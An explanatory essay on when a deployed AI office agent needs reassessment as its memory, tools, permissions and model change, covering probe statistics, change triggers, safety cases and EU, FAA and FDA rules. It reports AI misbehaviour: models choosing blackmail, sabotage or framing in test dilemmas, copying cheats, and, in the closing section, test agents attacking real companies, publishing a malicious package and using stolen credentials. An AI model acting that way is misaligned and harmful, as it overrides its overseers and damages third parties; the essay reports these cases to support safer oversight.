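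The best evidence for the objection is in Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. The team worked with older Claude models that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. It compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation lowered the average misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%.
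- Examples of the same kind in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model merely advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered it to about zero.

The advice conversations involved no tools and no temptation for the AI itself, so the improvement had to carry over to a very different situation. The model trained on them also did better on a broader alignment audit. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on the separate audits, and the team warns that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

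Two other projects support the same conclusion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on larger models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training, which substantially reduced misbehaviour of the kind Kutasov's team studied. But in the same study, two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on the earlier documents, so good behaviour in the training examples does not determine what a model carries over to new situations.

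Kutasov's paper also contains evidence against the objection. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, a change an owner can make in one line of the harness. The paper attributes the original failures largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training was good enough for chat assistants but did not carry over well enough once the models had tools.

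Lindsey (2026) gives a more pessimistic general judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov's team, also at Anthropic, which found that some methods carry over and others don't. That team tested older models in dilemmas staged by researchers and did not follow one agent through months of ordinary mail.

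Claude had a perfect record in Vaid's study, but an owner can't assume that a model that resists one kind of pressure resists them all. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The models and the setting were both different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The objection is therefore correct for some models and some kinds of behaviour, and a developer can measure how far it applies. If a model behaves almost identically whether its memory is empty or full, its tools are few or many, and its colleagues are honest or dishonest, an assessment that includes those comparisons should remain valid through many changes, whereas a high score from a single clean state doesn't give that assurance.

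### Keeping the agent as it was

An owner could make January's assessment last much longer by stopping the agent from changing. The owner would fix the model version, make the memory read-only and have software reset the permissions every night. For an agent with a narrow job, this may be the best choice.

The drawback is that the assistant stops learning, so it keeps sending Harlow's invoices to Leeds after the move to York. Owners have good reasons to keep memory on and to grant many of the standing permissions they do. The vendor may also withdraw the old model, and its successor could be better in most ways but worse at something the assistant does. In Anthropic's agent tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 against prompt injection, but it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared.

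What an agent reads can still change after the agent is frozen. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour because of a file that other agents wrote. A frozen office assistant could likewise start receiving legal complaints that nobody considered in January.

### Approving a range of states in advance

Assessors could also approve a range of states instead of one. In January they might approve the assistant for any combination of calendar, database and mail access, as long as it never gains access to finance files. Changes within that range would need no new assessment, and the premise that they go beyond what the assessors examined would be false.

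Assessing the full set of tools and permissions an agent could be given can work well. Ten optional permissions make 1,024 combinations, too many to test one by one, but an agent can never do more harm with some of the ten than with all of them. If assessors can show that the agent could not cause unacceptable damage even with all ten, they have covered the other 1,023 combinations too. This would be reasonable for an assistant that can only read public web pages and write drafts in a private folder.

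The shortcut works for an agent's capabilities but not for its behavior, because an agent with fewer tools may behave worse than one with more. For instance, it may turn to a powerful tool because the ordinary one is missing. To argue that the agent will behave well across the range, the assessors need to test several points within that range, including combinations they expect to cause trouble.

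Memory is harder to cover because there is no complete set of notes to test. Someone can always add another, and a longer memory is not simply a more dangerous version of a shorter one. If the owner lets the assistant store only a customer's address, preferred greeting and invoice format in fixed fields, assessors can reason about what the memory might contain. A free-text notebook could contain nearly anything, including "the boss hates being asked", so approving every possible notebook would amount to trusting the model's character after all.

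Software also has to enforce a range, and the range's limits have to cover everything the agent can reach, including payroll data that turns up in a permitted folder. The range can't sensibly include a model that does not exist yet.

Advance approval is least attractive when it has to cover a wide range of changes. To cover the September assistant, the January assessors would have had to approve an agent that reads strangers' mail, opens finance files and sends messages by itself. They would probably have refused, and that alone would have made it useful to ask them. Advance approval suits small, foreseeable changes, such as adding one more calendar or a hundred more addresses, much better than a change in what the agent is for.

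### What months of safe service prove

By October the assistant has handled thousands of real emails and nobody has complained, so it seems unreasonable to say that its owner knows less about it than in January. Deployment has advantages over testing because the requests and consequences are real, and the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

A common statistical rule of thumb puts a number on this evidence. If an agent has acted n times without causing harm, and the actions were independent and equally risky, then the highest rate of harm that remains plausible at the 95% level is about

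highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule applies to each kind of action separately, because nine thousand polite drafts provide no evidence of how the assistant handles a finance file. The counts below are invented.

| What the assistant did | Times, all without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted a reply | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Sent a reply unapproved | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
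| Opened a finance file | 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| Sent a finance file to an outsider | 0 | No limit |

For the case in the last row, safe service cannot replace the January evidence, because an unused permission leaves no record, good or bad. The assistant may never have sent a finance file to an outsider because it would refuse, or because nobody has yet made a request that makes sending one look reasonable. The log would be clean either way, so only a test that creates the opportunity can show which explanation is right.

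Even the upper rows are too optimistic. They include only harm that someone noticed, and an invoice sent to a plausible wrong address may go unnoticed for months. They also combine actions by different agents. The February drafts came from an assistant with no memory file, and everything before October came from another model. Counting only the new model's 600 drafts raises the highest plausible rate to 1 in 200.

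In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on an earlier system card, thezvi argues that AI risk keeps rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that "no big disaster yet" only modestly offsets this. A similar argument applies to a single agent, but it is easier to check because the agent's owner can list the memory, tools and permissions it has gained since deployment.

New evidence can weaken an alignment assessment even when the assessed system has not changed. One harmful action after deployment can refute a claim that thousands of safe actions only support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

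A record of safe operation is the strongest evidence that the assessment still holds for routine work. If an agent has sent 3,000 replies without a problem and its model hasn't changed, its owner has better evidence about how it sends ordinary replies than any test in January could have provided. The owner still needs to test or remove the permissions that the agent has rarely or never used.

### More risk from the same behaviour

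Suppose that the objections all succeed. The model's character is stable, the notes do no harm, and the assistant is exactly as likely to make a harmful mistake in October as it was in January. The January approval can still be out of date, because the cost of a mistake and the number of chances to make one have both grown. The average loss is

average daily loss = rate of harmful actions × actions per day × loss from each harmful action

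All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful actions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Actions per day | 50 | 400 |
| Loss from each harmful action | $100 | $20,000 |
| Average time between harmful actions | 200 days | 25 days |
| Average daily loss | $0.50 | $800 |

The loss is 1,600 times as large, because the extra work multiplies it by 8 and the higher stakes by 200. Probes that compare October's answers with January's would show no difference. The clean service record would not have given a warning either, since an agent with this failure rate has about a 41% chance of getting through 9,000 actions without a harmful one.

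An average loss of $800 a day may be worth accepting if the assistant does the work of several people. But the person who approved the assistant in January weighed its usefulness against a loss of 50 cents, so the larger loss needs a new decision, perhaps by someone more senior. If a single failure could ruin the company, the owner should look at the worst case rather than the average.

Better behaviour alone can hardly bring the average loss back down to 50 cents a day. At October's volume and stakes, the assistant would have to cause harm only once in 16 million actions. By the rule of thumb above, confirming that rate would take 48 million actions without harm, or about 330 years at 400 a day. If the owner instead limits what the assistant can do so that no mistake costs more than $100, the average loss falls to at most $4 a day, even if the assistant behaves no better than before.

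## Which changes should require a new assessment

The office assistant changes a little on most working days. Its owner can't repeat the January assessment after every new note, but waiting for a harmful mistake would defeat the purpose of assessing the assistant. The owner needs a rule, preferably written in January, for when to reassess it. The rule can be based on a fixed date, a list of events (such as a new model, a new integration or a wider permission), or a measured departure from the assessed state.

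### What each trigger misses and costs

Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to administer, and they can catch changes that nobody noticed, such as payroll data appearing in a folder the assistant is allowed to read. But if reviews happen every six months, a change made at a random time waits three months on average before anyone examines it. The owner also pays for an assessment even when nothing has changed, and reviewers who expect to find nothing may approve the assistant without checking carefully, as some managers do with lists of staff permissions.

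A list of events that require a new assessment can stop a change before it takes effect. If new integrations are on the list, the owner can first connect the customer database to a copy of the assistant and see what happens. Assessments triggered by dates or measurements usually catch a change only after it is live. However, a list misses any kind of change its writer left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. A list that mentioned only new versions of a program would not have covered that update. A long list also holds up harmless changes, and people who are tired of waiting may describe a change as something that isn't on it.

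A measured trigger responds to the size of a change, whatever caused it. The owner has to repeat probes every month to check whether the assistant acts differently, and keep an inventory to check whether it can read or do more than before. Both are needed because probes would miss September's finance access, which January's requests could not test, and an inventory would miss October's model, which has the same access as the old one. Both take regular work, and probes also raise false alarms. With 100 independent probes and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, at least one would raise a false alarm in 63% of months.

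### The problem of small steps

Suppose the owner decides to reassess the assistant whenever a change doubles the largest loss that one mistake could cause. Five changes then raise that loss by 60% each. None reaches the threshold, so the owner never reassesses the assistant, but together they multiply the possible loss by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5.

The remedy is to compare the agent with its last assessed state, not with last week's. If d is the measured difference between two states and τ is the threshold, the owner should replace the rule

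reassess if d(S(t), S(t − 1)) > τ

with

reassess if d(S(t), S(0)) > τ

In the example, the second change would then trigger an assessment, because the possible loss has grown by a factor of 2.56 since January.

Airlines and medical device makers already have rules for changes that accumulate. US airlines keep a log of changes to each aircraft's weight. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular 120-27F, they recalculate the empty weight when the logged changes add up to more than 0.5% of the maximum landing weight. They also normally reweigh each aircraft every 36 months, which catches weight that nobody logged. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration advised manufacturers in 2017 to compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then.

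The combined risk of several changes to an agent often differs from the sum of their separate risks. If the owner scores the right to send granted in July and the finance access granted in September separately and adds the scores, the total leaves out what the assistant can do with both, so the comparison has to cover the whole state. Undoing a change may not restore the old state either. If the owner grants access in March and removes it in April, the permissions match January's again, but the assistant's notes may still contain what it read in between.

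Small changes can also accumulate across assessments, because each approval creates a new S(0). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who infers that a new language model is safe because it meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of predecessors that ran safely for over a year. This inference is reasonable once, but test results vary, and assessors often accept a new version that is slightly worse than the old one. If they allow a loss of two percentage points each time, ten approvals could allow a loss of 20 points. The owner can prevent this by keeping the original January results and a fixed pass mark.

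### The office assistant under each trigger

The table shows what each trigger would do if the owner relied on it alone and kept January as S(0) all year. The dated reviews happen at the end of June and December. The event list contains new models, new integrations and wider permissions. The measured trigger uses January's probes and an inventory of everything the assistant can read and do.

| Change | Dated review | Event list | Measured departure |
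|---|---|---|---|
| March: memory file and read-only calendar | Waits until June | Reassess for the calendar, not for the memory | Probably below the threshold |
| May: customer database | Waits until June | Reassess | Reassess: it can read far more private data |
| All year: ordinary notes | June and December | Nothing | Reassess only if answers to the probes change |
| July: sends mail unapproved | Waits until December | Reassess, if the list covers harness rules as well as tokens | Reassess: mistakes now leave the company |
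| September: "temporary" finance access | Waits until December | Reassess, if somebody reports it | Reassess: the inventory has grown, though the probes show nothing |
| October: new model | Waits until December | Reassess | Reassess only if answers to the probes change |
| Another department saves payroll data in a permitted folder | Next review | Nothing | Reassess, if the inventory records contents and not just folder names |

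With the dated review, assessors would examine the least dangerous changes first, and the assistant would send mail by itself for more than five months before they assessed that change. The event list works well for the big steps, but notes never trigger an assessment. The measured trigger might not prompt an assessment of the new model, which would be a mistake if the model behaves differently only in situations the probes don't cover.

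A sensible owner would therefore use all three. They would hold back any change on the list of events until someone had tested it with everything else the agent has. Monthly measurements against S(0) would cover memory and changes made by other people. A yearly assessment would catch what both had missed, and could take much less work than a six-monthly one because it would no longer be the main protection. Not every trigger needs a full assessment. Adding a second read-only calendar might need ten minutes of thought, while the July change calls for testing the assistant with every connection it has.

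### Approving a design and maintaining an aircraft

Aviation regulators distinguish between approving a design and keeping each aircraft fit to fly. In the US, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. Part 21 of its regulations treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter for airworthiness, such as weight, strength and reliability. All other changes are major and need fuller FAA approval.

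A standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed expiry date but remains effective only while people maintain and alter the aircraft according to the rules. The owner or operator is mainly responsible for the aircraft's condition, and many private aircraft need an inspection every 12 months. The manufacturer can't take over this responsibility because it doesn't know what has happened to each aircraft since the sale.

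The same division suits agents. The developer can assess the model once for all its customers, but somebody has to maintain each agent that runs on it and log its changes, and for the office assistant only the owner can do that.

The comparison is less helpful for deciding when to act. Aircraft manufacturers' manuals list which parts wear out and when to replace them, but no developer can tell an owner how many notes make a memory unsafe, because in the experiments this depended on the memory's design, its content and the model that reads it. Two aircraft of the same type also stay much more alike than two assistants that have handled different mail for a year, so experience with one assistant is less useful for predicting problems in another.

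### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the US normally need a new FDA clearance or approval for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains a model. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again.

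Under the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled medical device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer proposes the plan and, once the FDA has agreed to it, decides whether a particular change fits. This is a working example of approving a range of states, and it is stricter than a list of permitted changes because each change must also pass its tests.

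The office assistant's owner could write a similar plan. It might allow the assistant to store customers' addresses in fixed fields and require a monthly test on 200 requests, with the previous month's memory restored if more than two addresses are wrong. The assistant could then store new customers' addresses without another approval. The plan could not sensibly cover a free-text notebook, because nobody can describe its contents in advance, or permission to send mail, because that changes what the assistant does.

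A plan for one system can also miss effects on another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes an invented hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it within an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if the office assistant's summaries feed an agent that issues refunds, the assistant's owner should test the refund agent too when the assistant gets a new model.

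### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives the most direct legal answer on when a changed AI system needs a new assessment, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers of these systems must first carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

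An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product safety law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act also exempts many private companies' existing systems until their design changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, or to argue that their changes are not significant.

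An assistant that answers complaints about deliveries probably falls outside the high-risk rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. The assistant could gain every permission in the table without triggering the EU test. But if someone asks it to rank the job applications in the shared mailbox, its purpose moves into a listed area, and the company could become the provider of a high-risk system.

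An agent may also drift into such work without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE, a think tank, considers a general assistant that gains tools and more autonomy, connects to a whole organisation's systems, and starts contributing to high-risk tasks by itself. It concludes that the rule on changes of purpose suits this case poorly because it assumes that somebody chose the new use. CERRE also worries about the opposite error, in which thousands of companies become providers because their personnel departments use a chatbot in ordinary ways. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper.

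If the office assistant were high-risk, a new integration could well count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, and its list includes external tools, additional data sources and revised instructions that unlock new abilities. Connecting the customer database would fit that list, but the change would also have to be unforeseen and affect compliance or purpose. A provider that assessed the assistant with the database in January would therefore not need a new assessment in May. This gives providers an incentive to define the first assessment broadly.

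Accumulated memory is a harder case. The Act makes an exception for changes to systems that keep learning in service, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. CERRE reads this as covering learning from users' interactions, within the limits of the original risk assessment. On this reading, a new address for Harlow would be an expected change, but a note that leads the assistant to stop checking before it sends would not. The exception was written for systems that learn, so it is less clear whether it covers stored notes used by a model whose weights never change.

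It is also unclear which of a thousand notes would count as the modification, because the definition refers to a change and each note may be trivial by itself. The law does use the right reference point, since it compares the system with what the initial conformity assessment foresaw, not with its previous version. Most office assistants have no such reference point because the law has not required anyone to assess them, so their owners need to create one by recording S(0).

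Guidance from the European Commission could settle some of this. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the duties for such systems is to follow. In June, CERRE was still expecting separate guidelines on substantial modification. Until the Commission decides otherwise, providers have to judge for themselves whether months of notes amount to a substantial modification.

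### Claims that reopen themselves

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A dynamic safety case also ties each important claim to an indicator, and the owner reopens the claim when its indicator changes. Each measurement that triggers a review therefore has a stated reason, and this can save work because the owner reopens only the part of the argument that has failed.

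UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires such indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. The manufacturer chooses a measure and a threshold for a claim, collects data from the cars in service, and treats a breach as proof that the claim is false. Engineers then look for the cause and may correct the safety case, update the software, restrict where and how fast the cars drive or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet.

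The office assistant's owner could do this with a page of claims. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Reopen the claim when | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages go to the right customer | Errors in a weekly sample of 200 messages | There is more than one | A person approves each message again |
| No single mistake costs more than $100 | Largest loss that present access allows | It exceeds $100 | Remove the access that raised it |
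| The assistant asks when information is missing | Share of probes on which it asks | It falls 5 points below January | Read the notes added since the last good result |
| The January tests describe this model | Model version | It changes at all | Keep the old version until the tests are finished |

A breach disproves a claim, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can also fail while its indicator stays within bounds, for example because the measure is too narrow. They suggest a second layer of monitoring for losses that no indicator predicted. If Harlow complains about an invoice sent to Leeds in a month when every indicator looked normal, the owner should correct the sampling as well as the address.

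The standard also distinguishes leading indicators, which warn of trouble, from lagging ones, which record harm after it happens. Lagging indicators alone do not meet the standard. For an assistant, the best leading indicator may be how often people correct its drafts. But from July the assistant sends mail without approval, so corrections fall to zero. On a chart this would look like a sudden improvement, just as errors started to reach customers. An owner who removes a human check needs to replace the evidence it supplied, so the first row of the table uses a sample of messages.

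Ratiu's team describes its work as initial. A car manufacturer can also pool data from a large fleet, which isn't possible for most agents. The owner of one assistant may see too few errors in a month to tell a decline from bad luck.

A dynamic safety case also needs to state clearly what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also included its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. If the argument excludes memory, a new memory file doesn't contradict it, but the argument then provides no assurance about an agent that has one. The reviewers recommend that a safety case justify how long it stays valid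 and state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Their contact with Google DeepMind was limited, so the company may have unpublished answers.

### What falls to the operator

Official guidance on agents assigns most of the work after deployment to the organisations that run them. The guidance with the widest backing is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US agency CISA (2026) released jointly with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A summary from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks, control their privileges strictly and monitor them continuously. Incremental deployment is good advice, but it produces a series of small changes whose combined effect a comparison with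 last week would miss. An owner who follows this advice should decide at the start how much total change to allow.

In its general framework for AI risks, published in 2023, the US standards institute NIST calls for post-deployment monitoring plans that include change management. Its older rules for government information systems, in SP 800-37, are more specific about triggers. Under those rules, an agency can renew a system's authorisation at set times or in response to events, such as a significant change. An agency that runs an AI agent could extend this existing procedure if it counts new memory and new access as changes.

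Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision in May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the framework asks organisations to assess and limit risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents supplied by others. An owner therefore can't assume that the developer's assessment is enough.

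OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as described in the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Because these reviews are triggered by stages in a model's release, a customer's agent that gains a database in May and finance files in September doesn't trigger one.

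OpenAI continues to monitor its models after release and investigates misuse and misaligned behaviour. It can combine evidence from several accounts, which no single customer could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for new risk assessments after deployment, based on monitoring and serious incidents. These measures could reveal a fault that affects many customers, but are much less likely to reveal that one company's assistant holds a forgotten access token or that its notes discourage it from asking questions.

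OpenAI reviews models before staff use them because a model then leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, even though only the model's access has changed. This reasoning is the most useful part of the procedure for an operator. The office assistant's owner gives it the same kind of new access in May, July and September, and is the only person who can do the review.

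## How to test an agent that carries months of state

In November, the office assistant has a new model, eight months of notes and several permissions that nobody has reviewed together. Its owner must decide whether to keep it in service and what it may do. Re-certifying it could take six steps. Researchers have tested the middle steps on agents, but the early and late ones are mostly proposals based on experience with staff accounts and servers.

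| Step | What the owner does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Records every tool, permission and credential, who is responsible for it and when the agent last used it | Common practice for staff accounts, a proposal for agents |
| 2. Remove | Takes away what recent work did not need | The same |
| 3. Freeze | Makes a memory snapshot and records the model and harness versions | Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested snapshots |
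| 4. Imitate | Runs a copy against imitation systems | The same team tested agents in sealed containers with fake credentials |
| 5. Compare | Gives the same probes to the copy, a memoryless twin and the assessed state | Tested for the twin, a proposal for the assessed state |
| 6. Decide | Renews the approval, cuts permissions, restores an older memory or rebuilds | Researchers have tested some ways to restore or repair memory, but not this choice |

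### The office assistant in November

The owner starts by listing everything the assistant can reach, including any token in an old settings file, and a person who can explain why each kind of access exists. The person listed for the finance files left the company in October, and the only explanation is the word "temporary" in a September message.

The list should also include the agent's open commitments and the conditions that trigger it to act unprompted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts both as part of an agent's lasting state. For the office assistant, these include a promise to reply to three customers by December and a reminder to chase an unpaid invoice.

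The log shows that the assistant opened 30 finance files in September and none since, so the owner removes its access to them. The owner does this before the tests so that they are run on the agent that will stay in service and there are fewer combinations to test. The owner also runs October's tasks on a copy of the assistant without the finance files, to check that nothing else depended on them.

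Next, the owner freezes the memory and sets up a test environment for the copy. The imitation mailbox accepts outgoing messages but delivers none. The imitation database has to include Harlow at its York address, because the notes mention Harlow. If the database contained only invented customers, it would contradict the snapshot, and the results would partly reflect how the copy handled the contradiction.

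Many of the 400 probes come from ordinary mail and ask for finished work, since direct questions tend to overstate accuracy. Others create situations that rarely arise in ordinary mail. In one, a stranger asks what discount another customer gets. In another, the owner urges the assistant to approve new bank details that nobody has checked. Some probes make the usual tool fail once, because agents often turn to more powerful tools after a failure.

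The owner then gives the same probes to three versions of the assistant. These results are invented.

| Version | Model | Memory | Failures in 400 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November copy | New | Eight months of notes | 14 |
| Memoryless twin | New | Empty | 5 |
| January state | Old | None | 4 |

The November copy and its twin differ only in memory, so comparing them measures the effect of memory. Comparing the twin with the January state measures the combined effect of the new model, harness, tools and permissions. The January assistant could only write drafts, so the owner can compare the content of messages but has no January baseline for sending them, and has to judge that against a pass mark set in advance. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model by November, leaving the owner with only the answers saved in January.

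In nine of its 14 failures, the November copy reveals one customer's terms to another. The owner renews the approval with fewer permissions. The finance access stays off, and a person must approve any message that mentions a price until the harness can hide other customers' notes.

### How many probes are enough

The difference between 14 failures and 5 could be luck. Both versions received the same probes, so the owner can look at the probes that only one version failed. Suppose both failed the same three probes, the copy alone failed 11, and the twin alone failed two. If the notes made no difference, each of those 13 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The notes are therefore probably to blame. Even if every disagreement goes the same way, there must be at least six to meet the usual 5% standard.

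A test with no failures is easy to overrate. The 3 ÷ n rule for months of safe service also works for independent probes. Its exact form, which is better when n is small, is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the assistant passes 40 probes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 7%. After 300 clean probes, the bound is about 1%. If the probes were typical of the assistant's work, a 1% rate would still mean four failures a day at 400 messages a day. Probes are usually harder than ordinary mail, so the real rate may well be lower, but the test can't measure how much lower.

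It takes even more probes to detect a small change. Suppose the failure rate was p₁ in January and is p₂ now. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the owner needs about

probes on each side = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This formula is for separate sets of probes, and reusing the same probes can reduce the number needed. The formula is only approximate when failures are rare.

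| Rise in failure rate | Probes needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% to 3% | About 765 |
| 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| 10% to 40% | About 30 |

Al-Tawaha's team used 40 probes for each office snapshot. That is enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40%, but it could easily miss one from 1% to 3%. An owner who can run only 40 should choose probes that expose the most serious mistakes, and should not treat a clean result as proof of a low failure rate.

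### Checking the results early

Probes cost money, so the owner may want to stop once the answer looks clear. Suppose the owner plans 765 probes on each side, checks the difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it meets the 5% standard. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% rather than 5%, because any of the five checks could produce one. An owner who wants the assistant to pass can make the opposite mistake by adding probes after a bad result until the figures look better.

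Sequential methods control the overall chance of a false alarm by fixing the stopping rule in advance and accounting for every look at the data. With five equally spaced looks, the owner can keep that chance at 5% by requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each look.

Another method, the sequential probability ratio test, allows a look after every probe. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s. To decide whether the assistant's failure rate is closer to 1% or 3%, the owner starts with the number 1 and updates it after each probe:

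after a failure, multiply by 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

after a pass, multiply by 0.97 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.98

The owner rejects the assistant if the number reaches 19 and accepts it if the number falls to 1/19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. Three failures in the first 20 probes are enough for rejection, and 145 passes in a row for acceptance. This test suits a monthly check against a fixed standard, but it doesn't compare two versions of the assistant.

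### Probes that share a memory

All these calculations assume that the probes are independent, but a single note can affect many of them. If the assistant has stored "the boss hates being asked", it may fail every probe that requires it to ask a question. Ten variants of the same request then provide little more evidence than one.

If the probes fall into groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then n probes are worth about

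effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For example, 300 probes in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, give about as much information as 81 independent probes. If none fails, the highest plausible failure rate is almost 4%, compared with 1% for 300 independent probes. Repeating each probe helps to measure random variation between runs, but running 40 probes ten times each tests fewer situations than running 400 different ones. The owner can learn more by writing probes about different customers, tools and kinds of mistake.

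Even perfectly varied probes test only one memory. The result applies to the November snapshot, and next month's notes may behave differently.

### Leaks and private data

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used read-only snapshots, which keep the probes out of the copy's memory. But a read-only copy can't write a bad note in one task and follow it in the next, a failure owners should look for. For probes that span several tasks, the owner can let the copy write notes, then discard it and restart from the snapshot.

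The probes also have to stay out of the live assistant's memory. If the owner saves the questions and correct answers in a folder the assistant can read, it may find them before the next test. A background process that summarises past conversations could also include the test conversations unless the owner keeps them in a separate account.

Snapshots create a privacy problem because they contain whatever customers have told the assistant, and test machines often have weaker protection than live ones. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, the company has to erase it from the snapshots too. Replacing real names with invented ones helps, but it can hide a fault. The registrar's assistant confused James Wong with James Wang, and might not have done so if the test had renamed them Peter Hill and Maria Lopez. The invented names should be as similar to each other as the real ones were.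 An owner can also limit who may open the snapshots and delete those no longer needed as a baseline or restore point.

### Test copies that reached real systems

The copy of the office assistant holds real addresses and may have a working token in its notes. If the test environment has a gap, a probe could send a real email to Harlow. Anthropic had a much more serious version of this problem in 2026.

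Anthropic began reviewing its test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. In each incident, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed until the review.

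- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to enter more of that company's systems.
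- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

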